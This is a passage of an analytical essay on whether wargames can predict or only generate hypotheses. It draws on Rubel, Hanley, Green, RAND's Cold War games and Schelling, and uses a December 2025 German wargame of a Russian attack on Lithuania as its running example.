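# Wargames as hypothesis generators and as forecasting tools

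## What a wargame is, what it is used for, and what is in dispute

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis, without real forces, whose course depends on its players' decisions. Players take the roles of governments, commanders or companies, choose what to do, learn the results, and choose again. The modern form dates from Prussia in the 1820s, when von Reisswitz and his son wrote rules for a *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame") and the chief of the general staff recommended it to the whole army. Armed forces still use wargames to train people, look for gaps in plans and compare options, as do businesses, emergency services and universities. People who design and study wargames have long disagreed about what a game's outcome is evidence of.

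A game played in Germany on 1 December 2025 illustrates the disagreement. The newspaper Die Welt and the German Wargaming Center at Helmut Schmidt University, the armed forces' university in Hamburg, brought together sixteen former officials, lawmakers and security experts. In the scenario, which begins in October 2026, Moscow claims a humanitarian emergency in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, as a pretext to seize the Lithuanian city of Marijampole. In Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026), Alexander Gabuev, a scholar of Russia who played Vladimir Putin, said that Russian troops moved through NATO territory for three days and nobody stopped them. An initial force of about 15,000 was enough, according to ERR News in *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'*.

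Euromaidan Press (2026) ran the headline *Wargame reveals Germany would freeze as Russia seizes Lithuanian territory*, while The Independent ran *Wargame simulating Russian attack on Nato suggests Kremlin could 'achieve goals'*. Most of the dispute is about whether a wargame shows what would happen or what could happen. Readers who take the game as a warning of what might happen will check something, such as whether the German brigade in Lithuania may act before Berlin has decided. But if they take it as evidence of what probably will happen, they have a reason to revise the odds that NATO's guarantee holds, and perhaps to move money and troops. The organizers have described the game both ways. Die Welt's account of the day, *war game* (2026), gives the aim as finding out how Germany and its allies would "actually respond". Three months later, the blurb for *Is NATO Misreading Putin's Risk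 Appetite?* (Gabuev, Drüten and Verbovszky, 2026), a podcast with the newspaper's correspondent and the center's co-director, was more tentative, describing how Russia "could potentially" attack and how the alliance "may react".

### What counts as a wargame

The most widely used definition of a wargame comes from *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) by Peter Perla, an American analyst. He defines it as a model or simulation of warfare in which no real troops take part and the course of events "affects and is, in turn, affected by" the decisions of players on opposing sides (quoted in Black and Darken, 2024, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making*). The important part is that players' choices change events, which then constrain their next choices. Perla later widened the definition from warfare to any conflict or competition (Bae, 2022, *Forging Wargamers*).

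The loop distinguishes a wargame from a computer simulation that runs without players. In its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the UK Ministry of Defence did not adopt the NATO definition of the time, "a simulation of a military operation, by whatever means", because that definition left out the players' decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's methods, has since taken the same view in its *NATO Wargaming Handbook*. If an automated system makes the decisions, the activity is simulation-assisted analysis.

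Wargames are harder to distinguish from expert discussions. Philip Sabin, who taught wargaming at King's College London for many years, complains that many so-called wargames amount to large unstructured discussions. In *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us*, Sabin (2021) reserves the word for exercises in which groups explicitly play roles with conflicting objectives and there is some way of settling what their choices lead to, so that each unscripted round starts from the consequences of the last. An expert on a panel can say "Germany would send the brigade" and move on to another topic, but a player who sends the brigade has to deal with what happens to it. NATO Allied Command Transformation is less strict than Sabin and counts the "seminar" game as a wargame although it has no formal procedure for settling outcomes, whereas the UK Ministry of Defence insists that seminar players must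 still face consequences.

A tabletop exercise is close to this border. It is a game in which participants talk through their responses to a scenario, usually with light rules. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places it between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players answer a prompt and explain their reasoning, but their answers usually have no consequences in the game. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. One facilitator can often run a tabletop exercise alone, which is partly why people who want a game about something new, such as a crisis over advanced AI, tend to start with one.

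### One turn of play

Most wargames proceed in turns. In an invented example set on the same stretch of Lithuanian border, the control team, which runs the game, tells each side what it can see. Red, playing Russia, has a column on the road. Blue, playing Germany and its allies, has a brigade in barracks and reports of drones overhead. The teams deliberate in separate rooms and hand in their orders. Red wants to mine the road out of the barracks, and Blue wants the brigade to block the column by nightfall. Someone then has to determine whether the brigade gets through. Control announces the result and moves the clock forward, and both teams begin the next turn from the resulting situation.

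Adjudication means deciding the results of players' moves. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the result. For example, a brigade on a mined road might need a five or a six on one die to get through, and it would have the same one-in-three chance whenever the turn was replayed under those rules. In free adjudication, an umpire uses professional judgement. A retired general might hear both sides' orders and rule that the brigade arrives six hours late. The German army used both kinds, according to Smith and Barker in a paper on training wargamers. Umpires can also compromise by consulting the table but overruling it when they see fit (semi-rigid adjudication), or by agreeing on an outcome with the players. In a matrix game, for instance, a player argues that an action should succeed, opponents argue that it should not, and the outcome is based on those arguments.

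Sabin reports that games that rely on judgement are the most common kind in governments, armed forces and universities. They need no rulebook and can represent anything from a platoon attack to a corporate takeover, but their results depend partly on the umpire. Sabin says umpires like to pick the likeliest outcome each time, since players resent bad luck, and that this makes the whole course of events far too average. If a game contains ten independent events, each with a one-in-five chance of a surprising outcome, the chance of no surprises at all is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. An umpire who always picks the likeliest outcome produces a game with no surprises every time. Other umpires choose plausible disasters to stretch the players, a habit Sabin calls "satanic adjudication".

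In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) worry that a control team can steer play, even unintentionally, toward the conclusion its sponsor wanted. Rigid rules offer some protection because outsiders can inspect them, but they still involve judgement, since someone has to decide, for example, what die roll a brigade needs to succeed.

### What people run games for

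Military doctrine sorts games by purpose. NATO Allied Command Transformation distinguishes learning games, which give players experience of making decisions, from analytic games, which give a sponsor information about decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence uses three categories: games for education and training, games that test plans, and games that inform senior leaders' decisions. Games within these categories vary greatly in size and design. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a survey of defense practice, describes a range from force tests with hundreds of participants to procurement games, in which the organizers keep the scenario fixed and repeat it many times to quantify the differences between a few pieces of equipment.

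Goldblum and Reddie's division of wargames into teaching (or education), exploration (or discovery) and analysis is the most useful one for the question of evidence. Each type has a different standard of success.

An educational game succeeds if its players make better decisions afterwards, almost regardless of who won. A discovery game succeeds if it reveals a question, an option or an obstacle that nobody had considered. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. This result was useful whether or not the game forecast the war well, because planners could check it by counting the ships. The government reworked its mobilization plans.

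An analytic game, as Goldblum and Reddie use the term, has to answer a question fixed in advance, such as whether a certain weapon makes escalation more frequent. This requires a comparison, because if players escalate in a game with the weapon, nobody can tell whether the weapon was the reason until other players have faced the same crisis without it.

Goldblum and Reddie think people often mistake discovery for analysis, and the terms used in doctrine make this mistake easy. The UK Ministry of Defence writes of "analytical ('discovery') wargames" as though the words were synonyms, and NATO Allied Command Transformation uses "analytic" for both exploring a problem and testing a hypothesis. A sponsor can order an analytic wargame, receive a day of well-informed improvisation, and then cite the outcome as if it were a measurement. This confusion seems to cause much of the dispute over prediction.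 People who deny that games can predict usually have improvised games in mind, while people who think games can support statements about probability usually mean a much rarer kind of game.

Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at the RAND Corporation, offered a finer classification in 2020, for games that inform policy. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize it, there are four types:

- **System exploration** games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop. A good one leaves the sponsor with a map of what the experts believe: which actors matter, what drives what, where the experts contradict each other. It is evidence about the beliefs first, and about the world only so far as the beliefs are sound.
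- **Alternative conditions** games vary the circumstances in which players decide and look at what changes. The product is a difference, for example that teams with a hotline waited longer before they fired than teams without one.
- **Innovation** games look for options that break with the status quo. The UK Ministry of Defence recounts a business game that worked this way, whatever its sponsor intended. The manufacturer FMC wanted to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics, and the players found that a different partner would suit the company better. One new option worth having is enough to justify such a game.
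- **Evaluation** games judge what players do against a standard, say whether a plan keeps a port open for ten days. The product is a verdict, and it is only as good as the standard and the adjudication.

System exploration and innovation games fit fairly well under discovery. Alternative conditions games belong under analysis, as do evaluation games if the standard is explicit. None of the four types is meant to produce a forecast. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advises sponsors that broad questions tend to yield areas for later analysis, while focused questions tend to yield more specific hypotheses, which still need testing.

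### Three kinds of claim

The argument about prediction is easier to follow with three kinds of claim kept apart. The Baltic game can illustrate all of them.

A possibility claim states that something could happen, for example that Germany could fail to act for three days after a Russian seizure of Marijampole. One run, meaning one complete play of a game, can support such a claim, especially if the players know the institutions they represent and nothing in the chain of events breaks a physical or political constraint. LRT (2026), the Lithuanian broadcaster, published the objection that Russia took the city in the game with 12,000 troops, although Lithuania's own armed forces are several times larger. If Lithuanian resistance would have stopped the column, the game has not shown even that its ending is possible.

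A conditional claim is about what tends to happen under given conditions. An example is that German leaders are more likely to fail to act if the United States holds back than if it takes the lead. This can be true even if the United States never holds back. The December game cannot establish it, because it was played only once, under one set of conditions. Someone would have to play the crisis many times with the United States holding back and many times with it taking the lead, and then argue that real chancellors resemble the players in the relevant respect.

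A likelihood claim states how probable something is in the real world, for example that there is a one percent chance that Russia seizes Lithuanian territory next year and Germany fails to act for three days. If the claim names an event and a date, as this one does, it is a forecast, and people can later score it against what happened.

An analyst needs numbers from outside the game to get from the conditional claim to the likelihood claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack next year is 2 percent, that the United States would hold back in half of such crises, and that Germany would fail to act in 80 percent of the crises where the United States held back and in 20 percent of those where it did not. The probability that an attack occurs and Germany fails to act is then 0.02 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 1 percent. Even a perfect set of games about the German cabinet would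 supply only the 80 and 20 percent figures. The attack's appearance in the game is no evidence of how likely an attack is, because the designers put it in the scenario.

With the same numbers, the chance that Germany freezes is 1 percent overall, 50 percent if there is an attack, and 80 percent if there is an attack and the United States holds back. "Germany would freeze" could refer to any of these, and most readers will probably assume it means 80 percent.

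Older games have attracted even stronger claims. Proud Prophet was a classified 1983 Pentagon game about nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to a book passage in the blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, it showed that a nuclear war, however it begins, ends in near-total destruction. This is the most extreme form of conditional claim, because it holds that the same outcome always follows if a nuclear war starts. Outsiders cannot easily check it because the official after-action report remains heavily redacted, according to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College.

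### The two positions

One side holds that wargames can show what is possible and raise good questions, but cannot show how probable anything is. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that "Wargames are not predictive." The UK Ministry of Defence says a game can illustrate that something is plausible but not predict that it is probable. In the strongest version of this argument, every result depends on particular players, one scenario and somebody's adjudication, so different players might reach a different ending. Nobody knows how the range of endings that games produce relates to the range of futures the world might produce, so how often an ending occurs in games is not its probability in the real world. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College built a theory of game knowledge around concerns of this kind. Games can still be useful if this is right. Sabin thinks their most distinctive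 contribution is to raise issues that even the designer had not thought of, and the Hoover Institution values them for explaining how and why players reached an outcome.

The other side replies that these are faults of the single, unrepeated game and that designers can fix them. Goldblum and Reddie agree that a one-off game represents only "a" potential future. But if researchers keep the rules constant, run the game many times, and randomly assign players to conditions that differ in one feature, they get a statistical record of how people decide, which might show which future is most likely. There is almost no real-world data on questions such as how a new weapon affects nuclear escalation, so it is fair to compare games with the expert opinion that researchers would otherwise rely on. Games may do rather well in that comparison. In the same handbook that calls wargames "not predictive",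 the UK Ministry of Defence cites research by Kesten Green (2005) that gives some evidence that role play predicts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does. The Ministry also accepts that multiple games allow firmer conclusions than one.

In a paper summarized on the page *wargaming research*, David Banks of King's College London argues that practitioners who call wargaming an art put it beyond systematic evaluation. He also argues that scholars who hold it to experimental standards remove most of what makes it distinctive, and cannot explain why some of the most famous games, which were not experiments, produced meaningful results.

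The dispute is over what a hundredth run of the same wargame adds, since nobody involved defends estimating a probability from a single run. Goldblum and Reddie think the extra run enlarges a sample of human decisions. Sabin thinks it mostly adds precision about one imperfect model, with no assurance that the real world behaves as the model does, and would rather put the same effort into a different game.

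## The argument that wargames cannot predict

Robert Rubel chaired the wargaming department of the US Naval War College when he wrote *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006), an article on what kind of knowledge games produce. He wanted a standard for telling sound games from worthless ones, because amateurs and con artists could run large, expensive games that looked successful but misled their sponsors. He concludes that a wargame "can never be truly predictive", but his reasoning leaves more room for prediction than that phrase suggests.

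### Rubel's reasoning

Rubel starts from the view that people understand the world through simplified mental models, and that a model is valid if it helps them solve problems. A rule of thumb about how far a fleet can operate from its base, for example, only has to be accurate enough that planners who use it make better choices than planners who do not.

Most games concern the future, so what players learn has to be useful then. If decisions can change what happens, some decisions are better than others. Rubel calls a decision "right" if its likely outcome benefits the person making it. A commander who knows which actions tend to cause which results will make right decisions more often than one who guesses, and Rubel says valid knowledge "is predictive to that extent".

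Rubel argues that no wargame can truly predict, because knowledge of cause and effect improves a commander's chances but does not guarantee the result. War is full of small accidents that no commander controls, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called "friction." If a radio fails or fog settles on an airfield, a right decision can end badly.

A game does yield knowledge, but that knowledge depends on many conditions. An engineer with sound formulas and good steel can be almost certain that a bridge will stand. A pollster is less certain, and a game theorist's answer depends on what the opponent is free to do. A wargame's result depends on still more, including factors that nobody thought to put in the game. Rubel calls such knowledge "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to potential links between causes and effects. For instance, the December 2025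 Baltic game could indicate that a humanitarian pretext slows a German decision, but not how often it does so.

### Five levels of indeterminacy

Friction alone does not prevent people from stating probabilities, just as insurers can price fire policies without knowing which house will burn. Rubel takes the rest of the argument from John Hanley, a former submarine officer whose 1991 doctoral dissertation sorted problems by their "indeterminacy", meaning what the person facing them does not know.

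| Level | What is unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that matters | How long a column of known length takes to cross a bridge at a fixed speed |
| Statistical | The starting situation, although its statistics are known | Where a submarine is, when intelligence gives the chance that it is in each area |
| Stochastic | The result of an action, although its odds are known | Whether a missile with a known 80 percent hit rate hits its target |
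| Strategic | What an opponent will choose | Which of two roads Red will take when Blue can guard only one |
| Structural | Which factors matter, how they interact, or what the decision-makers believe and value | Whether a German chancellor would send the brigade in a kind of crisis that has never happened |

At the statistical and stochastic levels, analysts can calculate probabilities with arithmetic. If there is a 30 percent chance that a submarine is in an area, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the search has a 15 percent chance of success. Strategic indeterminacy is harder because the analyst needs a theory of how the opponent chooses. Game theory sometimes removes that need. If Blue picks one of two roads by tossing a fair coin, it will meet Red's column half the time, whichever road Red takes.

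Structural indeterminacy is different in kind. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, explains why with the help of the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who studied the logic of combat simulation. Koopman treats a battle as a system that moves from one state to another, where a state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Let p(x) be the chance that the battle is now in state x, and a(x, y) the chance that a battle in state x moves next to state y. The chance that the battle is in state y one step later is

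p′(y) = Σ p(x) · a(x, y), summed over every state x.

Repeating this step enough times gives the probability of every possible ending, but the sum requires a complete list of states and a value for every a(x, y). An analyst who doesn't know which factors matter can't write a complete list, and any state left off it is implicitly assigned a probability of zero. If the analyst has never observed such a crisis, there are also no data for estimating the values.

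In 1960, for example, Admiral Chester Nimitz said that officers at the US Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often before the Second World War that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. Hanley (2017), in *Planning for the Kamikazes*, considers this an overstatement. If it is even roughly true, though, the frequency of kamikaze attacks in those games was zero, and it would have stayed at zero in another hundred games by players who had not thought of the tactic.

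The calculation also usually assumes that only the battle's present state matters, not how it got there. But commanders learn, so a general who has just lost two brigades to an ambush may decide differently from one who faces the same map without that experience.

Hanley aims these points mainly at the Pentagon's computer simulations of whole campaigns, which officials tend to trust more than games. Such simulations have to treat every unknown as statistical. Before the 1991 Gulf War, models predicted 30,000 American casualties, but there were about 300. Hanley also shows how quickly the number of possible states grows. If each side has three units and any unit can engage any enemy unit, there are 2^18 (about 262,000) possible patterns of engagement. If each engagement can also succeed or fail, there are 2^36 (about 69 billion). An ideal computer the size of the universe, running for longer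 than the universe has existed, could not work through every state of a battle with twelve units on each side.

The fundamental obstacle is probably the missing values of a(x, y), not the size of the list. An analyst can estimate a probability by sampling some paths through the battle without visiting every state, but cannot sample even one step without those values.

A person can still put a 5 percent chance on an event without listing every state of the world, and a long record of such forecasts will show how accurate they are. Hanley is pessimistic about these judgements too, and quotes research in which political experts did little better than dilettantes. But his argument establishes only that nobody can derive a probability from the game itself when the structure of the problem is unknown.

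### Why free games cannot show who would win

Rubel makes a separate argument about freely adjudicated games, in which the control team often needs play to reach a particular situation. Suppose a sponsor wants to study how Blue would retake a port. Control decides that the port must fall by the third move, and the umpires invent plausible losses that let Red capture it. The fall of the port is then no evidence that Red could take it, because control chose the result before the umpires invented its causes.

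Rubel saw something similar as an observer at the Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000. The game was meant to explore rapid decisions by commanders linked through computer networks. A small cell of experts within Control played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed the cell to decide quickly and aggressively. This let the commanders strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official report praised the speed that networks had made possible. Rubel thinks the political side of the game was too unrealistic to support that judgement, since a real president might have spent days deciding whether to shoot at all.

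Rubel still values free games for finding relationships and flaws in plans. His objection is weaker when umpires aren't steering the game toward a particular outcome. If such an umpire rules that Red takes the port, the ruling is an expert's prediction and therefore some evidence about who would win. But it is only about as good as the umpire's judgement, and the sponsor could have asked the umpire directly. In practice, Rubel thinks, the sponsor's aims, the schedule and the interests of other stakeholders govern how free games progress.

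In a rigidly adjudicated game, nobody can steer the outcome. Rubel proposes treating the record of such a game as "artificial military history" and studying it as Clausewitz studied campaigns, by establishing the facts, tracing effects back to causes and judging the means the commanders used. If Blue lost its landing force, for example, the analyst might find that the ships sat exposed for two turns after their air cover moved north. The analyst must then ask whether the same cause would operate outside the game. Blue players in Cold War games often lost landing forces this way, partly, Rubel thinks, because no real lives were at stake.

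This method works only if the rules represent combat well and the game is free of what Rubel calls artifacts, such as an umpire consulting the wrong weapons table. An unexplained result in a wargame may also reflect only a die roll, a limit that real history does not have. When Clausewitz could not explain a victory, he took the result itself as evidence of unseen forces, but Rubel refuses to treat a die as a stand-in for everything the designers left out. A rule-bound game can therefore show who wins under its rules, which is informative about a real war only to the extent that the rules are right.

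### McGrady's stronger claim

Ed McGrady, who spent more than 30 years at the research center CNA, goes further than Rubel. In *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*, published in War on the Rocks, he writes that "wargaming is not analysis" and that games are about understanding rather than knowledge. He describes a game as a messy event that nobody can repeat, and says observers often miss the best parts. It becomes an experiment only if someone painstakingly designs it as one. Its value lies in human ambition, fear and misunderstanding, and in the stories that players take away. Players may learn from a game that an enemy could target their supplies, but not how many tons a port must unload each day.

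Jon Compton, a senior analyst in the office of the US Secretary of Defense, describes six-month wargaming studies done there in War on the Rocks' *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming*. Teams built as many as five rigidly adjudicated games and played as many as 20 to 30 times, while other analysts ran models to check the games' assumptions. Compton says the results influenced war plans and major weapons purchases. He criticizes million-dollar games that conclude that "Cyber will be very important in future warfights".

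Compton's studies surely count as analysis. McGrady could reply that the analysis was in the models and comparisons made around the games. This would fit his remark that people can analyze wargames much as they study wars, which also can't be repeated. If so, his claim is mainly about playing the games, and is close to the milder view in a RAND paper, Schwabe (1994), *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, that gaming "is not a solution method" but can increase understanding alongside other methods.

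The contrast between understanding and knowledge is less helpful. By Rubel's definition, understanding that leads to better decisions is knowledge. Understanding can also be mistaken. If a minister leaves a game convinced that an ally will hesitate, that belief is true or false even if someone calls it a story.

Ellison and Shepherd (2024), in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?*, avoid this problem by treating wargames as thought experiments, whose insights are valid if players' decisions faithfully reflect their mental models, even when the decisions fail. That standard is reasonable for research on how officers think, but a sponsor who wants to know what Russia would do also needs the officers' mental models of Russia to be accurate.

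### What "cannot predict" might mean

One meaning of the claim that wargames cannot predict is that they cannot deliver certainty. Friction fully supports that claim, and Rubel seems to mean this by "truly predictive", since his stated reason is that right decisions do not guarantee success. But weather forecasts and election polls cannot deliver certainty either, and nobody in this dispute thinks that games can.

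The claim that wargames cannot predict can also mean that they provide no information about probabilities. Friction does not support this, because forecasters in other fields routinely deal with chance. Structural indeterminacy supports it in part. Analysts cannot treat the share of games with a given outcome as the real-world probability of that outcome without a separate argument that the games capture what matters. Rubel also warns against counting how often a result recurs across games that had different purposes.

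Eric Murphy, an Air Force officer and mathematician, thinks Rubel is too cautious. In *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, Murphy (2017) argues that if games could not serve as evidence because they differ from one another and their players behave artificially, political scientists would have to give up case studies and psychologists many experiments. He thinks a game can count for or against a hypothesis without proving or refuting it.

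A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose planners think there is a 50 percent chance that their plan has a fatal gap in its supplies. If the gap exists, a game will expose it 60 percent of the time. If there is no gap, a flaw in the game will make one appear 20 percent of the time. When a game does show a gap, the probability that it is real rises to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 75 percent. The original 50 percent could not have come from the game, but the game's result was a reason to revise it. But the 60 and 20 percent figures are also guesses, and the less anyone understands the problem, the worse those guesses will be. Murphy seems right that games can be evidence about probabilities, although it may be hard to say how strong the evidence is.

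"Cannot predict" might also mean that games predict no better than other methods. Rubel's premises do not support this claim, because experts, historians and computer modelers face the same structural indeterminacy. Rubel concludes that "We war-game because we must." Only comparing the methods on real cases would settle the question.

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, used role plays to forecast decisions in conflicts. Role plays resemble wargames in having people act out opposing sides. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) used eight real conflicts with the names disguised, including one in which Iraq and Syria came close to war in 1975 over a dam on the Euphrates. Some students acted out the conflicts, and their final decisions served as forecasts. Other students and 23 game theorists chose the most likely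 decision from a list, without role-playing.

The role plays produced the correct decision 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for the game theorists, 31 percent for the students who used their own judgement and 28 percent for chance. Role play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be, the median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role play. In *Assessing Game Theory*, a comment on Green's first five conflicts, Armstrong (2002) argued that the remaining biases in the design favored game theory, so the true advantage of role play was probably larger.

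These results are strong evidence against the claim that games predict no better than other methods, at least for some kinds of decision. They are weaker evidence against Rubel's argument about structure. Green used conflicts that had already happened and always included the actual decision on the list, which removed much of the structural indeterminacy before anyone played. The role plays also had no battles to adjudicate. Even so, single runs were unreliable. In a dispute between Dutch artists and their government, only 29 percent of the role plays reached the decision that the real parties made.

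In *Planning for the Kamikazes*, Hanley calls it "exceedingly problematic" to predict the outcomes of engagements with games, but says games have often predicted the factors that governed later campaigns. In February 1990, six months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, a US Navy study group gamed such an invasion. In the game, Iraq pushed on into Saudi Arabia, which it did not do in reality. But Hanley reports that the players found that the United States would need unusual coalition partners, would struggle to transport its forces and would have too few precision weapons on its deployed ships, all of which turned out to matter.

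This kind of prediction is useful because a navy can buy more precision weapons without knowing where the Iraqi army will stop. However, Hanley's evidence for it is weaker than Green's. He lists games that preceded famous campaigns and got important things right, but he doesn't count the games whose players worried about factors that never mattered. Without that count, planners can't tell how much to trust the next list of factors.

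### The prediction behind the advice

Using a game to give advice is hard to reconcile with saying that games cannot predict, because advice about what to do next makes sense only if some consequences are more likely than others.

One of Rubel's own examples of the problem is the Japanese fleet staff's game of the Midway operation, held before the battle in 1942. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were attacking the island. The planners ignored the question, and such an ambush destroyed the Japanese force. Rubel says the game should at least have led them to search the area more thoroughly.

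The fleet did not have enough aircraft to search for every possible disaster, so possibility alone was not enough reason to search for an ambush. A search is worthwhile if the chance of an ambush, multiplied by the losses the search would prevent, exceeds what the fleet gives up by diverting aircraft to it. If the losses prevented would be a hundred times what the fleet gives up, the chance has to be above 1 percent. The planners did not need to know whether it was 5 or 30 percent, but they did need to believe it was above 1 percent, which is a rough claim about likelihood.

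Rubel largely concedes this. His definition of a right decision refers to its "likely outcome", and near the end of the article he says that knowledge from a game is merely indicative and must be combined with judgement "to have useful predictive value". On this view, the game provides the ambush and the events that would follow from it, and an officer estimates how likely the ambush is. Rubel can therefore consistently deny that a game predicts while accepting that people use it to make predictions.

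The concession makes the quality of the prediction depend heavily on the officer, and Rubel does not think officers judge their own games well. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that the US fleet would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands before it could relieve the Philippines. Supporters of sailing directly from Hawaii to the Philippines still prevailed until the mid-1930s. Rubel recommends that disinterested people analyze the games and report in person to the head of the sponsoring organization, before the staff can soften the results.

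## What single expert games reveal beyond what the players already believed

A game that supplies possibilities, leaving an officer to judge how likely they are, is worth running only if some of those possibilities are new to the officer. Sceptics doubt that they will be, because the only inputs are the designers' scenario and rules, the players' beliefs, and the dice. On this view, a sponsor who pays for a game about a Russian attack learns what the players already thought about Russia, and could have learned it more cheaply with a questionnaire.

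A game contains only what people put into it, but they can know all the parts of an answer without having put them together. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine which positions are winning, yet players have spent centuries finding out which ones those are. The lack of outside input is a more serious problem when the designers have, in effect, put in the answer itself. This is hard to notice in a single game but easier to see in two early games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, because both had the same subject and the same name.

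*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs from the archives two "Cold War Games" built at RAND in the mid-1950s, one by its mathematicians and the other by its social scientists. In the mathematicians' version, players jointly ran nineteen countries with simplified economies, and a table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb attack. In the table's worst case, the target lost 60 percent of its capital and 40 percent of its population. Players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and a third player, running an imaginary Middle East, then occupied both. The social scientists thought the design was ridiculous. In their own version, regional experts played governments, referees ruled on moves, and three State Department officers joined the last round. They played four rounds between February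 1955 and April 1956 without anyone using a nuclear weapon.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* credits this restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That may be right, but it is hard to tell because the two designs differed in so many ways. The social scientists asked every team except the American one to do what its government would probably do, and referees could reject a move that did not fit a country's history. So a Soviet player who believed that Moscow would not start a nuclear war was not supposed to start one. Anyone who saw only one of these games could easily have mistaken its designers' assumptions for a finding about nuclear war.

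### The argument at RAND

*Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (1991) contains a 1964 debate about such games between Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones. Levine, an economist, had doubts about games as a research tool. Schelling, also an economist, later won a Nobel prize. Jones designed crisis games at RAND. They sent each other drafts by internal mail, and Levine republished them because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

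Levine worried that players who spend days inside one scenario find it more real than all the scenarios they never explored, and so mistake a plausible event for a probable one. He also thought that games combined "ersatz history" (scenarios far removed from present events) with "ersatz people" (players who differ from the leaders they represent), which would bias a game so badly that even its hypotheses might be worth little. He expected readers to treat any result that sounded like a policy conclusion as confirmed, much as headline writers did with the December 2025 Baltic game.

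Jones answered the point about ersatz history by arguing that a designer can start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to still be active in 1970, and they were. He claimed little for the method, saying only that he could "think of worse procedures", such as refighting the last war. His argument is a good defense of games about old quarrels, but it is less useful for games about something that has never been in the news.

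Using players as stand-ins for real officials is harder to defend, and RAND's own gamers conceded much of this criticism. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about European crises in the late 1960s. Jones designed the procedures, and Levine was among the participants. Averch and Lavin admit that players lacked the information and experience of real officials, especially those of other countries. They also admit that nobody in a game undercuts or diverts decisions, whereas real bureaucracies sometimes do this even to a president's decisions. They conclude that the games "do not serve predictive purposes" but can generate hypotheses for other methods to test.

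Levine's objection applies even to that modest use. But a hypothesis can be true wherever it came from, so how damaging the objection is depends on how much work it takes to test the hypotheses. A game that yields nine false leads and one good one is well worth running if an analyst can check each lead in an afternoon, but probably not if each check requires a six-month study.

Schelling defended games by defining them narrowly. A game has at least two separate groups making decisions, and no group knows what the others are planning or what they know. Such a game can produce bluffs, threats and misunderstandings that no single author could invent. An author can write that Blue withdraws its ships as a gesture of goodwill and that Red misunderstands, but the author already knows what the gesture means and so cannot judge how easy it is to miss. Schelling compared this to hiding a face in a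 drawing. The artist cannot stop seeing the face, and has to show the drawing to someone else to learn how well it is hidden.

By this definition, some of RAND's games lost part of their advantage. The North Flank Exercise, one of the three that Averch and Lavin describe, had 17 participants and ran for two afternoons. The teams planned in separate rooms for about an hour at a time, then met and revealed their contingency plans to each other.

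Even when teams are kept apart, they may not learn anything from each other. *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence, Jones and colleagues, 1987) reports two games about measures meant to make rival powers' military activities less alarming to each other. The players tended to focus on their own beliefs and ignore evidence about the other side's intentions, and the games provided no evidence that the measures reduced the risk of misunderstanding. A sceptic can fairly say that these players left with the beliefs they brought. But the result also supports Schelling, because the designer of a reassuring measure knows what it is meant to convey and has to test it on other people to find out whether they will notice.

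### What Schelling's "impossibility theorem" proves

Schelling made his most famous argument for games later, in a 1987 essay. He wrote that nobody, however rigorous his analysis, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem, and it is true because anything on the list has already occurred to its author.

Someone who wants to find such things therefore needs outside help, but a game is only one possible source. A colleague who reads the plan, a history of earlier wars or a table of random misfortunes might also supply it. The theorem leaves open whether what the outsider suggests is true. If a Red player blocks a port with hijacked ferries, Blue has a new idea but still doesn't know whether Russia could hijack the ferries or would want to.

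A single expert game can show players that something they believed is false. Suppose Blue's planners think that withdrawing ships is an unmistakable gesture of goodwill, but Red's players, who are competent and trying to understand, take it as preparation for an attack. That one misreading proves the planners wrong, because it shows that informed people can misread the gesture. It doesn't show how often people would misread it or whether the leadership in Moscow would.

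The theorem also holds for groups. Twelve players can think of more things than one analyst can, but they can't list the things that would occur to none of them.

### Where the surprises come from

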